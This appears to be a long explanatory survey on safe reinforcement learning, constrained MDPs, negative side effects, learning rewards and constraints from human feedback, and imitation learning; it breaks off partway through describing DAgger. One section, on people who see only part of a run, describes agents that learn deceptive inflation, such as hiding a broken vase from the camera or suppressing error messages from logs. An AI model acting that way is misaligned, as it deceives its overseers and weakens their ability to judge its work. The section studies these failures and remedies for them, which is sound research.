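# Learning agent behaviour and safety constraints from human feedback in sequential decisions

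## Why an agent has to learn what it must not do

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its designers usually state its objective as a number to maximise. Over a long run of decisions, the agent meets situations its designers didn't foresee, where that number covers only some of what people care about. Researchers in planning, robotics and reinforcement learning (training agents by trial and error against a numerical score) have therefore looked for ways for people to teach agents the rest. A person can show the agent what to do, correct it, stop it, approve or reject its actions, or compare its runs. All these methods use the same mathematical model of a task.

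### States, actions, rewards and costs

The model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write it as

$$M = (S, A, P, r, \gamma).$$

$S$ is the set of states, the situations the agent can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number the agent receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

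A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$, the sequence of states and actions in one run. The value of a policy is its expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

which adds up the discounted rewards of a run and averages over all the runs that the policy might produce. An optimal policy is one that makes $J$ as large as possible.

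Suppose a robot has to cross a room and receives a reward of $r = -1$ for each step, with no discounting. The straight line takes 6 steps and knocks a vase off its stand. The way round takes 10 steps and harms nothing. The returns are $-6$ and $-10$, so the optimal policy breaks the vase. The robot has not malfunctioned, and a better planner would only find the straight line sooner. Even if the detour took only 7 steps, the robot would still break the vase.

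Suppose now that somebody has noticed the vase. One remedy is to subtract something from the reward when it breaks. Another is to count the damage separately, and this gives the constrained MDP, or CMDP. It adds a cost $c(s,a)$, a number that measures harm, and a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

The goal is to choose the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost stays within the limit. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit. In the room, suppose the cost is 1 on the step that breaks the vase and 0 on every other step. With a limit of $d = 0$, only the long way is allowed. With $d = 0.5$, the best policy is to toss a coin at the start, which brings the average down to 8 steps and breaks the vase in half of all runs.

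A limit on average cost still allows some breaches, and for some harms one breach is too many. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm, where exceeding a torque limit once can ruin the hardware. Such cases need a hard constraint, which forbids a state or action outright. Because costs are never negative, an expected total cost of zero means that the cost is zero at every step. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses this to write a hard constraint as a CMDP. According to the paper, most earlier work on safe reinforcement learning set the limit above zero.

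### Effects that the model leaves out

A CMDP helps only once someone has written down $c$. Nobody has done that in the original room, and the broken vase is what the planning literature calls a negative side effect. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) defines these as "immediate, undesired, unmodeled effects" of an agent's actions on its environment. "Immediate" means that the harm follows directly from an action in a state, so feedback can attach to that pair. Whether an effect is "undesired" depends on whose vase it is. "Unmodeled" excludes cases where the robot has a cost for breaking vases but breaks one anyway because the time saved outweighs that cost.

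*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) starts from a general definition, in which $N(\zeta, E)$ is the probability that a side effect occurs when the agent follows trajectory $\zeta$ in environment $E$. For immediate, or Markovian, side effects, $\zeta$ is a single state and action. The definition also covers harm that depends on a longer stretch of behaviour, but the paper's method of learning from feedback handles only immediate side effects.

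A side effect is avoidable if some policy completes the task with $N = 0$ on every trajectory it can produce. Breaking the vase is avoidable, but avoiding it takes 4 extra steps. If the stand were in the only doorway, the side effect would be unavoidable, because the robot could only break the vase or stay where it is. Even an avoidable side effect may not be worth avoiding. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that if a robot needs ten times as long to push a box around a rug, its owner may prefer some dirt on the rug. Slack is the loss in task performance that a user accepts to reduce side effects. In the vase room, a slack of 4 is just enough to keep the vase intact.

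Side effects can come from incomplete knowledge even when the objective is right. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for gulls standing in the street. The passengers wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but their software had no information that a gull moves if the car edges forward. The developers later added it.

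### Why a list of prohibitions is not enough

A designer can give the agent a rule against breaking vases. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, grant that this works for any harm the designer foresees, but ask what happens when there are "many different kinds of 'vase'", such as an electrical socket the agent could short or a wall it could damage. People also forget to state rules they have never had to state. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, observe that a friend asked to make toast will not smash the plates, though nobody thinks to forbid it. Other hazards emerge only when a product reaches new homes. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a hazard that emerged only after the product went on sale in Asia.

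A rule about driving can go wrong even when the relevant quantity is easy to name and measure. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole or an animal. This is good driving at low speed around a real obstacle, but not on a clear road at high speed, or in bad weather. A tight limit on time spent outside the lane would forbid the justified swerve, while a loose one would permit the unsafe drift. Designers can add conditions for speed, weather, the size of the pothole and the behaviour of the animal, but each condition needs its own threshold, and an elaborate rule can also have unintended effects.

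Yet a person who watches the drive can often tell whether it was acceptable. Learning from feedback relies on judging a run being easier than writing the rule for it. Low and colleagues offer the lane case as an illustration. Each of the twelve control tasks in their main experiments has a fixed cost and a fixed threshold, both hidden from the agent, so those results do not test whether feedback captures the kind of context that matters in driving.

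### From the vase to the first planning methods

Amodei and colleagues posed the side-effects problem in roughly its present form, listing it first among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. They argued that an agent whose objective covers only one aspect of a large environment is in effect indifferent to everything else, so it may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain.

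Some of the remedies they sketched need no human feedback. One is to penalise change itself, measured as the distance between the present state and the starting state. But an agent with that penalty would resist every change, including those that other people make. Another is to compare the present state with what would have happened had the agent done nothing. But doing nothing is not always harmless. A robot carrying a heavy box, for example, should not suddenly let its motors go idle. In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues developed the idea into a penalty for making states unreachable. Saisubramanian and colleagues objected in their 2020 overview that such baselines ignore human preferences and may penalise all side effects, including welcome ones.

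Other planners can ask a human for permission. In a method that Zhang, Durfee and Singh published in 2018, the agent has a list of features of its environment that it might not be allowed to change. It first looks for a plan that changes none of them. If it finds one, it follows that plan. Otherwise, it asks the human which features it may change. In the vase room, such a robot would walk round the vase without asking, provided that the vase was on its list.

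*Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) dropped that proviso. Its agent begins with no knowledge of its side effects, gathers feedback, learns a penalty function (an estimate of how bad each action is in each state) and plans again within the slack. Earlier work had assumed that every side effect was avoidable; with slack, the agent can also reduce those it cannot eliminate. In one test, a simulated grid with puddles, the task gave a penalty of 1 for moving fast and 2 for moving slowly. Splashing through a puddle at speed carried a separate, hidden penalty of 5, or 10 with a pedestrian nearby. Feedback greatly reduced the splashing.

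The same questions now arise for agents built on language models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies favours between such agents that can damage an absent team's work. Penalising harmful favours reduced the harm, but partly because the agents helped each other less. Automatically reporting the errors an edit had caused worked better. When the report identified the responsible code, the rate of harmful favours fell from 43.9% to 20.7%, while the rate of favours granted rose from 77.5% to 87%. Prohibitions also do not teach an agent everything it should do. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares ways of training agents on negative examples, which are actions they must not produce. None of the trained variants learned to ask when a new task involved an ambiguous contact.

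### A policy, a reward or a constraint

Suppose that the owner of the vase leads the robot round it once, in 10 steps. What should the robot take from this?

The robot could copy the owner's policy, turning left in this cell and going straight on in the next. This is imitation learning, and it suits a task that will recur unchanged, because the robot does not need to know why the owner went that way. But if the door moves to another wall, the copied policy will still lead the robot to the door's old position.

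The robot could instead infer a reward under which the owner's route is the best available. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts this approach with imitation and identifies the main difficulty, which is that many rewards produce the same optimal behaviour. Even if the robot already knows that each step carries a penalty of 1, any vase penalty above 4, such as 5 or 50, explains the detour. An inferred reward lets the robot plan in other rooms and weigh harm against other things.

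The robot could instead keep the task reward as it is and learn only a cost or constraint, in this case that vases must not break. A constraint and a penalty can lead to different behaviour in a new room. If the detour there takes 12 extra steps, a robot that learned a penalty of 5 will break the vase, because 5 is less than 12, while a robot with the constraint will walk round it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that a constraint keeps a state off limits whatever the new rewards and transitions are, while a penalty may not. Which is better depends on the harm. Most owners would give up a vase if the detour were long enough, and if the stand is in the doorway, the constrained robot never crosses at all. A hard constraint is more natural for a car and a pedestrian, the example in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference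 for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

Constraints can carry over to new tasks because tasks differ more in their goals than in the harms to avoid. Amodei and colleagues noted that a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. A policy combines the goal and the prohibitions in one rule, with no simple way to separate them, but a separate constraint can be added to a new reward. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), the learner infers constraints from drivers turning left and right, then uses them to plan for going straight, which no driver had demonstrated. *ILCL* (2025) reports that its learned constraints gave an average violation rate of 7.8% in new environments, which is good for a benchmark but would be dangerous around pedestrians.

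Learned constraints can also transfer badly because they forbid too much. The owner's single walk is consistent with a ban on every cell she did not step on, and Kim and colleagues warn that such over-cautious constraints generalise poorly to new rewards. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports this effect after transferring constraints learned on a simulated four-legged robot to a simpler robot and to a copy with two legs disabled. The paper's own constraints allowed expert-level performance, but those from two comparison methods ruled out so much that the new robots earned less reward than one trained with no constraint.

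The other failure occurs because the learned constraint depends on what the demonstrator can physically do. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that safe demonstrations alone cannot distinguish states where failure has happened from states where it has become inevitable, since a safe expert enters neither. A learner that watches a car avoid a tree therefore rules out both the tree and the positions and speeds from which that car could no longer miss it, which depend on the car's brakes and steering. A heavier vehicle that relied on the same constraint could enter a state the constraint allows and be unable to stop. This problem does not arise in the vase room, because the robot halts after every step and the two sets of states are therefore the same.

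## What each form of feedback is assumed to mean

A learner, the program that infers a reward or constraint from feedback, observes what a person does, such as pushing the robot's arm, pressing the stop button or choosing between two videos, but not what the person wants. To infer what the person wants, it must assume how those actions relate to their wishes. If that assumption is wrong, even honest feedback can teach the agent something false.

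### The formats

| Format | What the person sees | What the person does | What the learner concludes | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The task, or one state of it | Performs the task, or shows one action | This behaviour is at least as good as the alternatives | High: takes skill and usable controls |
| Correction | The robot acting | Replaces its action or pushes it onto another path | The corrected behaviour is better than the robot's | High: the person has to keep watching |
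| Stop signal | The robot acting, or its planned path | Halts it | Standing still is better than continuing | One press, but constant watching |
| Approval | One action in one state | Says yes or no | The action is acceptable or unacceptable | Low per question, but many questions |
| Approval with severity | One action in one state | Also grades the harm as mild or severe | How large the penalty should be | A little more than approval |
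| Ranking of two actions | Two actions in one state | Picks the safer | The chosen action is better | Low |
| Comparison of two trajectories | Two runs, or clips of them | Picks the better | The chosen run has more total reward | Moderate: the person watches both |
| Accept or reject a run | One whole run | Accepts or rejects it, or gives a score | The run as a whole was good enough or not | One answer, after watching the run |
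| Gaze and other implicit signals | The robot or the scene | Looks, frowns or gestures | Depends on the signal | Almost none, but needs sensors |

Corrections and stop signals are both interventions because the person acts while the robot is running. A demonstration can cover a whole task or a single step. Anand and Saisubramanian use a single-step format they call demo-action mismatch, in which the person shows a safe action in each of several states and the robot compares each one with the action its own policy would take.

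Implicit signals are the hardest to interpret. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them from explicit feedback, which a person gives consciously, and adds that any answer also depends on the person's state, such as how much they know and how tired they are. For gaze, Anand and Saisubramanian's learner marks an action acceptable if its outcome lies in the person's average gaze direction. But people also look at what worries them, so under this rule an owner who stares at the vase in alarm would teach the robot that driving into it is acceptable.

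### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one interpretation that covers most of these formats. They treat feedback as a choice from a set of options $C$, even when nobody has listed the options. The person picks the option with the highest reward, or one close to it. Since rewards belong to trajectories, and a button press is not a trajectory, a grounding function $\psi$ turns each option into the trajectory it stands for. The probability that the person picks option $c^*$ is then

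$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)},$$

where $r(\xi)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\xi$. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At $\beta = 0$ all options are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost always picks the best.

Suppose the owner of the vase would accept up to 10 extra steps to save it. The straight line then has a total reward of $-6 - 10 = -16$, and the way round has $-10$. If the owner is shown both routes, they pick the way round with probability $1/(1 + e^{-6\beta})$. This is 50% at $\beta = 0$, 65% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.8% at $\beta = 1$. With two options, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which most methods for learning from comparisons use.

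To infer the reward, the learner applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid c^*) \propto P(c^* \mid r, C)\, P(r).$$

Bayesian inference starts with a prior probability $P(r)$ for each candidate reward $r$ and multiplies it by the probability of the observed choice under that reward. Each further choice adds another factor, with its own $\beta$, as long as the choices are independent given the reward.

The formats differ only in $C$ and $\psi$:

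- In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories on the screen, and each stands for itself.
- In a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories that the person could have performed. The learner has to guess this set. If the joystick cannot produce the best route, a learner that includes that route in $C$ will conclude that the person rejected it.
- In a ranking of two actions, the options are the actions. The learner scores each by its Q-value, the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards.
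- In a physical correction, the options are all the pushes the person could have given. A push $\Delta q$ stands for the path $\xi_R + A^{-1}\Delta q$, where $\xi_R$ is the robot's planned path and the matrix $A^{-1}$ spreads the push smoothly over the points before and after it.
- With a stop button, the options are to press it or to do nothing. Doing nothing stands for the run the robot was about to complete. Pressing stands for the same run up to that moment, followed by standing still until time is up.

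The formalism adds a way for the robot to learn from the stop button. If the owner halts the robot one cell before the vase, it can infer that carrying on would have been worse than never reaching the other side, and it can use that inference in its next run too.

Jeon and colleagues interpret a person's acceptance or rejection of a run relative to what the person expected, although it would be simpler to treat the answer as the reward itself. They cite studies in which people rewarded and punished a robot in this way. They therefore ground a reward in the run the robot made, and a punishment in the run the person expected. On this reading, a person may accept a run from a clumsy robot and reject the same run from a skilled one.

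The formalism also covers information that nobody meant to give. If a carpet beside a paved path is spotless, people have presumably chosen to walk round it, and the robot should too. The form of feedback a person chooses is also informative. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it probably thought a correction would not be enough.

For a person who never errs ($\beta \to \infty$), the formula reduces to a set of inequalities in which the chosen option has at least as much reward as every other option. For the owner's walk round the vase, the inequality is $-10 \ge -6 - w$, which again shows only that the vase penalty $w$ is at least 4. Occasional errors reveal more about the size of the penalty, because they are rarer when the difference in reward is larger. At $\beta = 1$, an owner with a vase penalty of 5 picks the way round 73% of the time, against 99.8% for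 an owner with a penalty of 10. The learner needs the value of $\beta$ to use these frequencies, since doubling the rewards and halving $\beta$ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used such inequalities to measure how much each feedback format narrows down the reward. With five answers in a small grid world, demonstrations left the fewest candidate rewards, because each one ranks a run above every alternative from the same starting point. Stop signals left the most. With unlimited answers, comparisons narrowed the reward down most, and the paper proves this in general. A comparison can rank any two runs, while demonstrations and corrections can only rank runs that start from the same point, and a stop signal only compares a run with its own beginning.

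These results assume a teacher who makes no mistakes. How much the robot learns also depends on which questions the teacher is asked, as well as on the format of the feedback. In a grid with lava, the robot learned more from stop signals than from comparisons of randomly chosen runs, because the simulated teacher mostly stopped it at the edge of the lava, whereas two random runs rarely differed in whether they touched the lava. Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. For example, if the vase stands in the only doorway, every completed run breaks it, so the robot can't learn what the vase is worth by comparing completed runs.

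### False labels from true answers

Some planners turn each answer directly into labels without using probabilities. Anand and Saisubramanian's learner marks actions as acceptable or unacceptable in the states it asks about, then trains a classifier to predict the labels in other states. It converts the labels into penalties of 0 for no side effect, 5 for a mild one and 10 for a severe one. The labels are easy to plan with, but several of the rules that produce them go beyond what the person said.

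Consider a state in the vase room with four actions. Going forward breaks the vase, while going left, right or back is safe.

Suppose the robot starts forward and the owner corrects it by steering left. The rule for corrections labels left as acceptable and the other three actions as unacceptable. Forward is unacceptable, but right and back are acceptable, so two of the four labels produced by this one correction are false.

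For rankings, the learner draws two of the four actions and asks which is safer. Three of the six possible pairs contain only safe actions (left and right, left and back, right and back). The owner answers these at random, and the rule marks the action not chosen as unacceptable. Half of all possible questions therefore produce a false label, however careful the owner is. Even if the learner asks all six questions once, there is a 75% chance that one safe action loses to both of the other safe ones and gets two "unacceptable" labels and only one "acceptable". Many repetitions would help, since a safe action wins two-thirds of its comparisons in the long run and going forward wins none.

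Demo-action mismatch marks the robot's action as unacceptable whenever it differs from the owner's demonstration, even if both actions are safe. For example, the owner might go left where the robot's policy would have gone right, so going right is marked unacceptable. If the owner and the robot each pick one of the three safe actions at random, the robot's action is marked unacceptable two times in three.

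Approval avoids these errors. The robot gets four correct labels from four questions, though it has to ask more often. But the rule treats every rejected action as severe unless the person grades the harm. In Anand and Saisubramanian's version of the vase room, breaking a vase on a carpet is a mild side effect with a true penalty of 5. After a plain rejection, the robot would assign it 10 and make an 8-step detour that its owner thinks excessive, whereas approval with severity would lead it to assign the correct penalty.

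These errors all make the robot too cautious, but a more dangerous error occurs when every option is harmful. If a person ranks two harmful actions, the rule marks as acceptable whichever one the person picks. Similarly, if a person corrects the robot in a state where every action does harm, the rule labels the least harmful action as harmless.

Correction reduced side effects with the fewest queries in Anand and Saisubramanian's simulations, despite its false labels. Approval needed more queries, and ranking was less effective. One likely reason is that a correction always gives the robot a safe action, and wrongly forbidding other actions does no harm until the robot needs one of them. The comparison also measured only the penalty for side effects, which does not increase when the robot avoids something harmless.

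The choice formula handles the same answers better because it treats them as comparisons, whereas the labelling rule turns "better than" into "acceptable" and "worse than" into "unacceptable". Under the choice formula, the correction to the left means that left is at least as good as the other three actions, which is true. When the owner ranks left above right, a reward that values them equally gives this answer a probability of 0.5, and a reward that scores right 5 lower than left gives it 0.993 (at $\beta = 1$). The learner therefore favours the second reward, which is wrong, by about 2 to 1. But if the owner picks right next time, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.007, and the two answers together favour the correct reward by about 37 to 1.

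### How reliable people are

The calculations so far take $\beta$ as known. In practice, researchers often leave it out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or use the same value for every format. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this matters by simulating people who gave demonstrations, comparisons or stop signals in small grid worlds, with errors set by a true $\beta$. For calibration, the learner was given four rewards that the simulated person pursued, collected five answers for each, and chose the $\beta$ that made those answers most likely. It then used five more answers to infer an unknown reward. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted $\beta$ led to much better behaviour than $\beta = 1$, and nearly as good as the true $\beta$ did.

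Overestimating $\beta$ did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the owner with a vase penalty of 10 carelessly picks the straight line once. If the learner assumes $\beta = 0.1$, this slip has a probability of 35% under the true reward, so it is only weak evidence against that reward. If the learner assumes $\beta = 1$, the probability is 0.25%, and the learner nearly rules out the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward fits the answers at least as well as any other reward, whatever $\beta$ the learner assumes. They advise guessing low when no good estimate is available.

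People also make systematic errors, which no value of $\beta$ describes exactly. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who neglect the long term, focus mainly on the most intense moments of a run, or overestimate the chance of a good outcome. Fitting $\beta$ helped with the first two biases but not the third. Even where it helped, it often did much worse than a learner given the exact bias.

Reliability also affects which format is most informative. A demonstration can reveal a lot because it is a choice among all possible trajectories, but in the simulations it was the most informative format only when people were reliable. Someone who demonstrates almost at random usually produces a trajectory that reveals little, whereas a well-chosen comparison limits them to two informative options. An agent that chooses its own questions therefore needs a good estimate of $\beta$ to choose the format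 as well as to interpret the answer.

Ghosal and colleagues then ran a study with seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. Fitting $\beta$ improved learning from demonstrations. For comparisons, it did no worse than the default, because people answered almost perfectly. However, the researchers had deliberately given the demonstrators slippery controls, so the study supports fitting $\beta$ when one format is hard to use but provides little evidence about how hard demonstrations normally are. Calibration also requires people to adopt a goal someone else gives them, which may not always be possible.

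### Learning from several formats at once

If formats have different weaknesses, combining them might help. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six formats: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and descriptive preferences. A description gives a value to a group of similar states and actions, and a descriptive preference compares two such groups. Of the ten simulated environments, six had moving bodies such as a walker and a swimmer, one had a robot arm and three had road traffic.

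A program generated all the feedback, without human participants, from the true reward and the behaviour of well-trained agents. To make a correction, for example, it placed an expert agent in the state where a weaker agent had started and kept the expert's run if it earned more reward than the weaker agent's. Each dataset held 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups for the descriptive formats. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each format and then trained new agents to maximise the learned rewards.

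Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, but demonstrations worked best for the swimmer. Comparisons, the usual choice for training language models, had no general advantage. In three environments, some formats produced agents as good as the expert, but in others, including the swimmer and a four-legged "ant", the agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

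When the researchers added errors to the answers, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those learned from descriptions. However, a reward's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well agents trained on it performed. Rewards learned from demonstrations and corrections correlated less with the true reward, yet agents trained on them performed nearly as well as the expert with a simulated humanoid.

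Descriptions may have succeeded largely because the feedback was simulated. The program computed each description from the average true reward of a group of similar steps, so the learner received something close to the correct reward for single steps. A rating or comparison only gives information about the total reward over a segment. Few people could state such averages, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are hard to collect in practice.

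The researchers combined all six formats by averaging their reward models, and also tried giving more weight to models with more certain predictions. The combination matched the best single format for a running "half-cheetah", but for a two-legged walker it did no better than the average single format, and sometimes worse. Preliminary tests suggest that combining a few selected formats works better than combining all six.

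Simulated people like these all apply the same standard, with random errors, but real people apply different ones. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 36 people scored a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game in which the player looks for three cards that match by certain rules. Everyone agreed that finding the right cards deserved a score near 10, but they disagreed about partial credit. Nine people based it only on how many correct cards the robot had picked, seven only on how many matching rules its cards satisfied, and twenty on both.

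Georgiou and colleagues fitted a simple scoring rule to each person and used it to label millions of simulated boards. Models trained on these labels solved between 3.2% and 100% of new boards, depending on whose rule they learned from. Each rule was consistent and sensible, and familiarity with machine learning did not make someone's rule significantly better. The people were not making mistakes, so a single $\beta$ cannot represent this variation.

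It is often unclear whether variation in human feedback is error. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined live feedback from 50 people and found very different scores for nearly identical stretches of behaviour in the same run, which it treats as inconsistency. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people often gave different ratings to runs with similar true returns, and the paper suggests that some of the difference reflects preferences that the official reward leaves out. A learner that treats all variation as noise would discard those preferences. The paper also cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed preference-learning algorithms on anyone but themselves.

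It is also unclear what people judge when they compare short clips. The standard formula assumes they compare the total reward in each clip. Suppose one robot takes three steps towards its goal while another takes three steps in a circle. Both earn $-3$, so the formula predicts an even split, but most people would prefer the first. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that summed rewards fail to match human judgments. Its simulated people instead judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. They also judge whole trajectories, which makes it harder for the learner to tell which steps mattered.

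### People who see only part of the run

The choice formula assumes that the person knows what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop that assumption. In their model, the person sees an observation $o$, such as a log or a video, and forms a belief $B(\xi \mid o)$ about which trajectory produced it. They then choose by the expected reward under that belief. A learner that wrongly assumes a full view will infer

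$$r_{\text{obs}}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(\xi))}\big[r(\xi')\big],$$

where $o(\xi)$ is what the person sees of trajectory $\xi$. This is how good the run looks, up to an added constant, and training then makes the agent look as good as possible.

Suppose the owner watches the robot through a camera that does not cover the vase. She sees the robot cross in 6 steps and thinks there is a 20% chance that it broke the vase. She values the run at $-6 - 0.2 \times 10 = -8$, which is higher than the $-10$ for going around. The run's true value is $-16$, because the robot did break the vase. If she keeps answering on this basis, the robot learns to break the vase where she cannot see it.

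Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent's behaviour looks better than that of the truly best policy, and the person overestimates it by more. The definition does not require intent to deceive. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) defines an evaluation error as the observed expected return minus the true expected return. Here the error is $-8 - (-16) = 8$.

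A suspicious owner creates a different problem. Suppose she assumes that any 6-step crossing broke the vase, and thinks there is a 30% chance that a 10-step crossing did too. She then scores the 10-step route at $-13$. If a 12-step route passes in front of the camera and lets her see that the vase is intact, she scores it at $-12$, so the robot learns to take it and wastes two steps on reassuring her. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: the agent does worse at the task so that the person underestimates it less. They prove that when the state fully determines what the person sees, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of the two faults relative to a truly best policy that does not look best.

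The paper's examples involve an agent that installs software while a person reads the log. If the person trusts an error-free log too much, the agent learns to hide error messages. If the person is too suspicious of a quiet log, the agent learns to print long reports nobody wants. In simulation, the agent's behaviour switched at almost exactly the levels of trust the theory predicted.

One remedy is to build the person's belief into the learner. Given $B$, the learner can use expected rewards under $B$ in the choice formula and search for a reward that explains the answers. Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings where the usual method failed, and they found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

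In the remaining setting, the person's answers did not determine the reward. A successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the answers fixed only an average value for the two cases. A reward that strongly favours suppressing errors fits those answers perfectly. In general, two reward functions produce identical answers if the difference between their total rewards has the same average under every belief the person can form. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no such ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

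*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a related error, which arises when the beliefs come from an inexact model of how the environment changes. It compares these beliefs with those the true dynamics would give for the same actions and observations, and analyses how the mismatch affects a reward learned from preference comparisons.

Evaluators can have a full view and still form an incorrect belief about what happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the hand appeared to be holding it. A learner that assumes they approved of what the hand actually did rewards hovering. If it knew that the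 evaluators believed they had seen a grasp, it could attribute the approval to grasping.

Writing down a person's belief about every possible trajectory is unrealistic, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as "the hand is holding the ball". The true reward depends on which features are present, while the person's feedback depends on which features they believe are present. The learner can use a richer set of features instead of the person's exact list if a linear map can translate it into the person's features in a way that fits their beliefs, and if the observations cover enough combinations of features. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of large pretrained models could supply such a set, but have not yet tested this experimentally.

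Other remedies change what the person knows. Lang and colleagues mention combining many judgments that are easy to collect, based on a partial view, with a few that are harder to collect, based on a full view. They also suggest letting the person question the agent about the parts of the run that matter. The owner could then ask whether the vase is still standing, but she would need a way to make sure the robot's answer is true.

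## Learning behaviour from demonstrations, corrections and interventions

The simplest way to learn from a demonstration is to copy it. When the owner of the vase leads the robot across the room, the robot records each state and the action she chose there. It then trains a classifier to predict the action from the state. Researchers call this form of imitation learning behavioural cloning.

If a robot trained on its owner's demonstrations turns one cell too early, it moves into a cell the owner never entered. It has no example to follow there, so its next choice is more likely to be wrong too. A photograph classifier doesn't have this problem, because getting one picture wrong doesn't affect which picture it receives next.

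### Why small errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on how bad this can get. Let $\pi^*$ be the expert's policy and $\hat\pi$ the copy, and let each of the $T$ steps in a run cost between 0 and 1. If the copy disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that the expert visits, the expected total costs satisfy

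$$J_c(\hat\pi) \le J_c(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The bound is tight, because in some tasks the extra loss grows with the square of the run's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains this informally. If the robot errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, its first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and a robot that never recovers loses the remaining $T-t+1$ steps of a run of length $T$. With a 1% error rate, such a robot loses on average 0.5 steps in a run of 10, 2 in a run of 20 and 37 in a run of 100. If it could recover immediately from every error, it would lose an average of 1 step in a run of 100.

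More demonstrations do not always help. Ross and colleagues trained a policy to imitate a person's steering in a racing game. It did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and showed it little about how to recover from its own mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the policy trained to imitate it got stuck when it stood right against one.

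### DAgger: asking about the robot's own mistakes

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is to collect the expert's advice in the states the robot reaches. They called it DAgger, for "Dataset Aggregation":

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The robot runs its current policy. In early rounds, the expert's action can replace the robot's at random steps, so that a poor policy does not waste the whole run.
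3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in every state of that run.
4. The learner adds these answers to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the full collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the learner keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

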